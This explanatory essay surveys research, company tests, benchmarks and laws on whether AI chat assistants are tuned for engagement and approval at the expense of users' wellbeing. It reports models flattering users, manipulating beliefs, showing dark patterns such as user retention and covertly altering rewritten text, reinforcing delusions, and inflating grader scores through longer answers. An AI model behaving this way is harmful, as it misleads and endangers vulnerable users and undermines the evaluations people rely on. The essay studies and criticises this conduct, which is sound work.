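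Social media companies faced this choice earlier. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users in February 2023 about posts chosen for them by Twitter's engagement algorithm and the latest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest posts, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the algorithm's selection of political posts.

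The researchers then re-ranked the posts by what each user said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. A chat assistant trained on stated preferences could have the same problem, since people tend to prefer a chatbot that takes their side. No participant used the re-ranked feed over a period of weeks, so the study does not show whether people would have come back to it.

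The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and had trained a model to predict the answers and demote the bad posts. In a test, users saw less objectionable material but opened Facebook less often. Although the company had a workable measure of quality, it chose a weaker version that did not reduce visits.

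YouTube surveys some viewers, asking them to rate videos from one to five stars, and trains a model to predict how others would have answered. This lets it use a small number of survey responses to inform billions of recommendations. Developers could train an assistant on predictions of users' regret in the same way, with the usual risk that it learns to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

### OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance

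Since October 2025 OpenAI has tested whether its models encourage emotional reliance, which its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes as unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. A language model grades the answers against OpenAI's policies. After an update that month, GPT-5's rate of compliance with these policies in the difficult test cases rose from 50% to 97%.

The size of such an improvement depends heavily on who measures it. The same update was also meant to improve answers to people with symptoms such as psychosis or mania. Windows Central and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* between them give three results for mental health conversations:

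| Who judged | Comparison | Fall in unsatisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grader, difficult cases | Previous GPT-5 | 89% (from 73% of answers to 8%) |
| OpenAI's estimate for real traffic | Before the update | 65% |
| Mental health experts, sample of 677 | GPT-4o | 39% |

The cases and the older models differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the experts' result suggests that the problem is not as close to solved as the automated result alone would imply.

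OpenAI's newer tests use a simulated user who keeps pressing the model over a long conversation, because some failures appear only after many messages. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on models it released in August, gives these scores:

| Model | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | 81.6% |
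| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 90.1% |

Between June and August, the share of messages that broke the emotional reliance policy rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. Scoring each message separately understates this increase. If every message had the same independent chance of a violation, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 20% chance of containing at least one with the June model and a 55% chance with Sol. Violations probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower both figures. OpenAI also chose the cases to be hard.

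OpenAI considered Sol comparable to its predecessor on emotional reliance and significantly worse on self-harm. It released the model because tests with real users had shown no increase in bad answers on either subject, and said it would investigate why the results differed. OpenAI had also put live results ahead of testers' doubts when it released the flattering GPT-4o, but this time the live test at least measured harm rather than approval.

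In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol on tests of emotional reliance, self-harm and mental health. It was still running these tests in October, when it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI has also used the simulated users in these tests to improve its models. This is a good use for them, but it makes later scores less informative, since a model may learn to handle the simulation better than it handles people.

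Longer answers can also inflate scores on OpenAI's health tests, because graders award points for each item on an expert's list and a longer answer has more chances to earn them. OpenAI had its models answer at different lengths and estimated that an extra 1,000 characters added nearly eight points out of 100 on HealthBench Hard. It now subtracts that advantage, which is a sensible correction but depends on somebody having noticed the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) extends expert grading from emergencies to everyday stress and difficult relationships, where longer answers may have the same advantage.

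### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand and were more common in personal matters such as relationships. Users rated the potentially harmful conversations higher than others. This is a strong reason not to train on ratings alone, although the method cannot confirm that anyone was harmed.

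Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers covered by its safety framework in 2025. The company's paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested a model on about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour when the researchers told it to manipulate them, but the frequency of its manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether it succeeded. A test that only counts tactics may therefore rank models in the wrong order.

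Microsoft has made promises similar to OpenAI's. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, wrote in October 2025 that the company was not chasing engagement or optimising for screen time. Microsoft also added an optional Copilot style called Real Talk, which is meant to challenge users' assumptions. Neither the promise nor the option came with a measure that outsiders could use to check it.

### DarkBench, HumaneBench and Transluce

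*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots for "dark patterns", a term borrowed from website designs that trick people into things like unwanted subscriptions. Its 660 prompts are meant to elicit six kinds of behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products, sycophancy and attempts to keep the user attached (user retention). Other models judged the answers of 14 models and found dark patterns in 48% of answers on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. Sycophancy was the least common pattern, at 13%. Llama 3 70B showed the user-retention pattern in 97% of the relevant tests.

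The prompts invite the behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. The most common pattern, at 79%, was "sneaking", in which a model changes the meaning of a text it was asked to rewrite, though some of these changes may be poor editing.

In late 2025, the group Building Humane Technology tested 15 models on HumaneBench, a set of about 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. The benchmark scores answers from −1 to 1 on principles that include respect for the user's attention. TechCrunch reported that GPT-5 scored 0.99 on long-term wellbeing and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89. All the models improved when told to put wellbeing first, but about two-thirds became actively harmful when told to disregard it. A good score under default settings is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a companion app whose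 developer writes its own instructions, as xAI did for Ani.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in both tests. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested 77 model versions released up to July 2026, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in a mental health crisis. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for.

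The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This is good evidence that developers can reduce a harmful kind of agreement when they try, and that some have tried harder than others. The remaining failures often occurred when a model treated a crisis as a practical task, for example by helping to write farewell notes, which would count as successes if the model were judged on task completion.

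All these tests rely on automated judges, which is a weakness. In ImpactBench, most experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Its rankings also changed with the weight given to each behaviour, so a company could truthfully advertise any ranking in which it came first.

### Training for wellbeing

Measuring wellbeing before a release is easier than training for it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the ICML conference, that every provider should offer at least one widely available mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in to this mode and could ask the assistant to act as a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could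 overrule it.

Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, and no rating of a single answer would penalise it. They suggest three signals that could, from cheapest to most expensive:

- **Markers in each answer.** A grader checks for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. Researchers would still have to show that these markers predict better lives.
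- **Predicted outcomes.** A model learns to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, which gives training something to reward before the outcome is known.
- **Whole conversations.** The company follows up later and rewards conversations that led to less regret.

The main obstacle to training on wellbeing and task success is that companies learn about outcomes late and rarely. If a user reports feeling better after a month and 200 answers, the company can't tell which answers helped. It can use predictions of the outcome to divide the reward among those answers, but someone must first decide what counts as a good outcome.

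Follow-ups also require the company to ask about people's private lives, and the answers would be especially useful to an advertising company. Anderson and colleagues therefore want follow-ups to be voluntary and minimal. They respond similarly to the charge of paternalism, by letting users choose and leave the mode, but concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Another objection is that reminders and menus could make new training unnecessary. They answer that a model trained for approval would keep undermining such features.

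The voluntary mode has a problem that they do not resolve. The people most likely to choose a coach already want to hear criticism, while somebody sliding into a delusion has little reason to switch. A mode that few people used would also leave the company's ordinary incentives unchanged. Better advice may not be enough either. They cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their wellbeing did not improve.

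### Less flattery or more stubbornness?

A model can stop giving in to users by ignoring what they say, so reducing sycophancy may be harder than it seems. Ma, Zou and colleagues tested for this in two ways in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026). They pushed back without evidence on a model's correct answers and counted how often it gave in. They also supplied a relevant note after wrong answers and counted how often the model corrected itself.

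Researchers trained four small open models to resist pressure, using four sets of questions. The training succeeded in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in nine of those 12 the model also became worse at correcting itself. In the starkest case, a Llama model gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often on a fact-checking test, but accepted good evidence about 50 points less often. The same model improved in both respects on questions about obscure people and things, so resisting pressure doesn't always make a model worse at correcting itself.

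Training on both goals together reduced the problem but did not remove it, possibly because the parts of the model that drove the two behaviours overlapped a good deal. The models were also less likely to accept the same note when the user presented it as their own opinion. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and were answering factual questions, and larger ones may separate the two behaviours better.

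A company should therefore never report a sycophancy score on its own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues apply the same principle to personal advice by also counting how often a model wrongly blames the user. They also give the model both sides' accounts of the same quarrel, which exposes a model that excuses everybody. Their training cut the share of quarrels in which the model excused both people from 62.9% to 26.6%.

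### Laws and outside audits

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must make clear that a companion is not human where a user could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An early draft would also have restricted rewards designed to encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part, so the law does not stop companies from training on engagement.

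The European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative and deceptive AI techniques since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban applies only if a technique materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that slightly flatters a billion people would probably fall outside the ban, because no single user could show much harm.

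In the United States, Senator Edward Markey's bill on chatbot advertising to minors has not become law. A ban would mostly make OpenAI's existing promise legally binding.

Outside testers can already disagree with a company in public. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra applied the company's rules for teenagers better than Sol in all six categories it tested. In October, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI had graded its models against its own rules, and a parent may want stricter ones.

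Such tests examine how a model behaves but don't show what the company rewarded. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposes regular independent audits of AI advertising systems and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align models. Transluce's evaluation shows that companies will grant some access, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let it study how their consumer apps differ from the versions developers use. An auditor of engagement incentives would instead need records of the signals in the reward model and the figures managers saw when they chose which version to release.
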